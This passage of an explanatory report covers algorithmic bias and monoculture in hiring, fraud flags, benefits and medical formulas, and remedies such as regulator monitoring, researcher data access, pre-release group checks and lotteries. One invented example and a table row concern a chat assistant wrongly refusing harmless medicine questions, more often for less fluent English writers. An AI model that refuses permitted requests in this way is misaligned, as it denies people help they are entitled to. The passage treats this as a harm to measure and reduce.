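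They also want agencies to watch the labour market for systemic rejection. The reports that large US employers filed with the EEOC could not reveal it, because they contained only totals for each employer's staff. Agencies could use their investigative powers to obtain vendors' records, which follow the same applicant across employers. If privacy rules prevented this, agencies could look for indirect signs in surveys of how long people stay unemployed, though those signs would be weak because many other things affect how long it takes to find work.

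Third, the researchers propose that agencies monitor how many employers depend on the same algorithms. They give two reasons unrelated to bias. An outage at one vendor could delay hiring at thousands of organisations, and employers that rely on the same vendor might compete less for staff. The law already forbids employers from agreeing with each other on wages.

The researchers also suggest that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access to their data. The European Union's Digital Services Act already does this for online platforms with at least 45 million EU users. The researchers worry that their own findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data voluntarily, and a legal requirement would remove the advantage of withholding it. Governments would need to protect applicants' privacy, since the most useful records link each person's applications and often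 include their race.

These measures reduce a gap only if somebody acts on the findings. Black and colleagues make the same criticism of audits and impact assessments, which mostly require companies to document a problem. They propose requiring a company that finds a gap to search for a better model and adopt one if it exists. Outsiders need a vendor's development records to judge whether such a model was available, so access to those records would be as useful as access to the outcomes.

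### Checks before release

A developer can estimate a rule's total burden before anyone uses it. It can run the old and new versions on the same sample of people or requests, measure the error rate for each group, and multiply each rate by the number of decisions it expects for that group. In an invented example, a developer is considering an update to a chat assistant that receives 50 million harmless questions about medicines a month from fluent writers of English and 5 million from less fluent ones.

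| | Fluent writers wrongly refused | Less fluent writers wrongly refused | Total wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 500,000 (1%) | 100,000 (2%) | 600,000 |
| Update | 250,000 (0.5%) | 150,000 (3%) | 400,000 |

The update cuts wrongful refusals by a third overall but increases them by half for the smaller group, so a developer who checked only the total would release it. About 3,800 test questions from less fluent writers would usually be enough to detect a rise from 2% to 3%, and a model can answer that many with little compute. Finding questions that resemble what people in each group really ask is harder, since invented users can give misleading results.

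The developer of a hiring program should also count the people it rejects for every position. The Pymetrics simulation shows that this is practical. The developer could repeat the simulation before each major update and hold back any update that increased this count.

Pymetrics trained its models to avoid gaps between groups, but the models still had them, which is a reason to check for gaps again on real decisions after release. Developers also choose their own tests, and a company that expects a bad result has a reason not to test for it. A rule that requires the check, with a limit on the gap set in advance, would make a bad result harder to explain away.

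### When the remedies conflict

Using different decision rules spreads errors across more people, but Hedden and Raghavan argue that it makes a bias harder to trace. A single shared rule is also easier to fix, as the correction of the kidney formula showed.

If employers share a ranking but run separate lotteries for applicants near the cutoff, auditors can still test the ranking for bias, and they can test the lotteries if employers record each applicant's odds. The separate draws also make it less likely that the same applicants near the cutoff are rejected everywhere. The lotteries would not correct a heavily biased ranking, so the developer should look for a less discriminatory model first.

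Searching for such a model could reduce variety if every vendor ended up with a similar one. That loss seems small in the hospital simulations, where equally accurate models already chose nearly the same patients. Human review creates a more serious conflict, because each override makes outcomes less predictable and could bring back the prejudice that a consistent rule was meant to avoid. Employers should therefore record overrides by group and check them as they check the software.

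The best remedy depends largely on whether places are limited, whether each case has a right answer, and whether people can try elsewhere.

| Kind of decision | Remedies that suit it | Remedies that suit it badly |
|---|---|---|
| Screening for jobs or college places | A search for a less discriminatory model, then separate lotteries near the cutoff | One lottery result shared by every employer or college |
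| Fraud flags on bank accounts | Quick human review, and vendors that use different information | A lottery, which would block some honest customers by chance |
| Benefits claims | Human review with new evidence, and correction of the rule for everyone | A lottery, which would refuse some people who are entitled to help |
| Formulas that measure illness | One public formula, which researchers check against patients' later health | A different formula at each hospital |
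| Refusals by chat assistants | Checks by group before and after each release | Human review of every refusal, because there are too many |
| Criminal justice | An individual hearing | A lottery, because guilt does not depend on a comparison with other defendants |

Using different vendors helps much less with benefits than with bank accounts, because a claimant usually has only one agency to apply to. A second program would be useful there only if the agency ran both on the same claim and sent disagreements to a person. Even then, the agency would miss claims that both programs wrongly refused unless it also reviewed a random sample of refusals.
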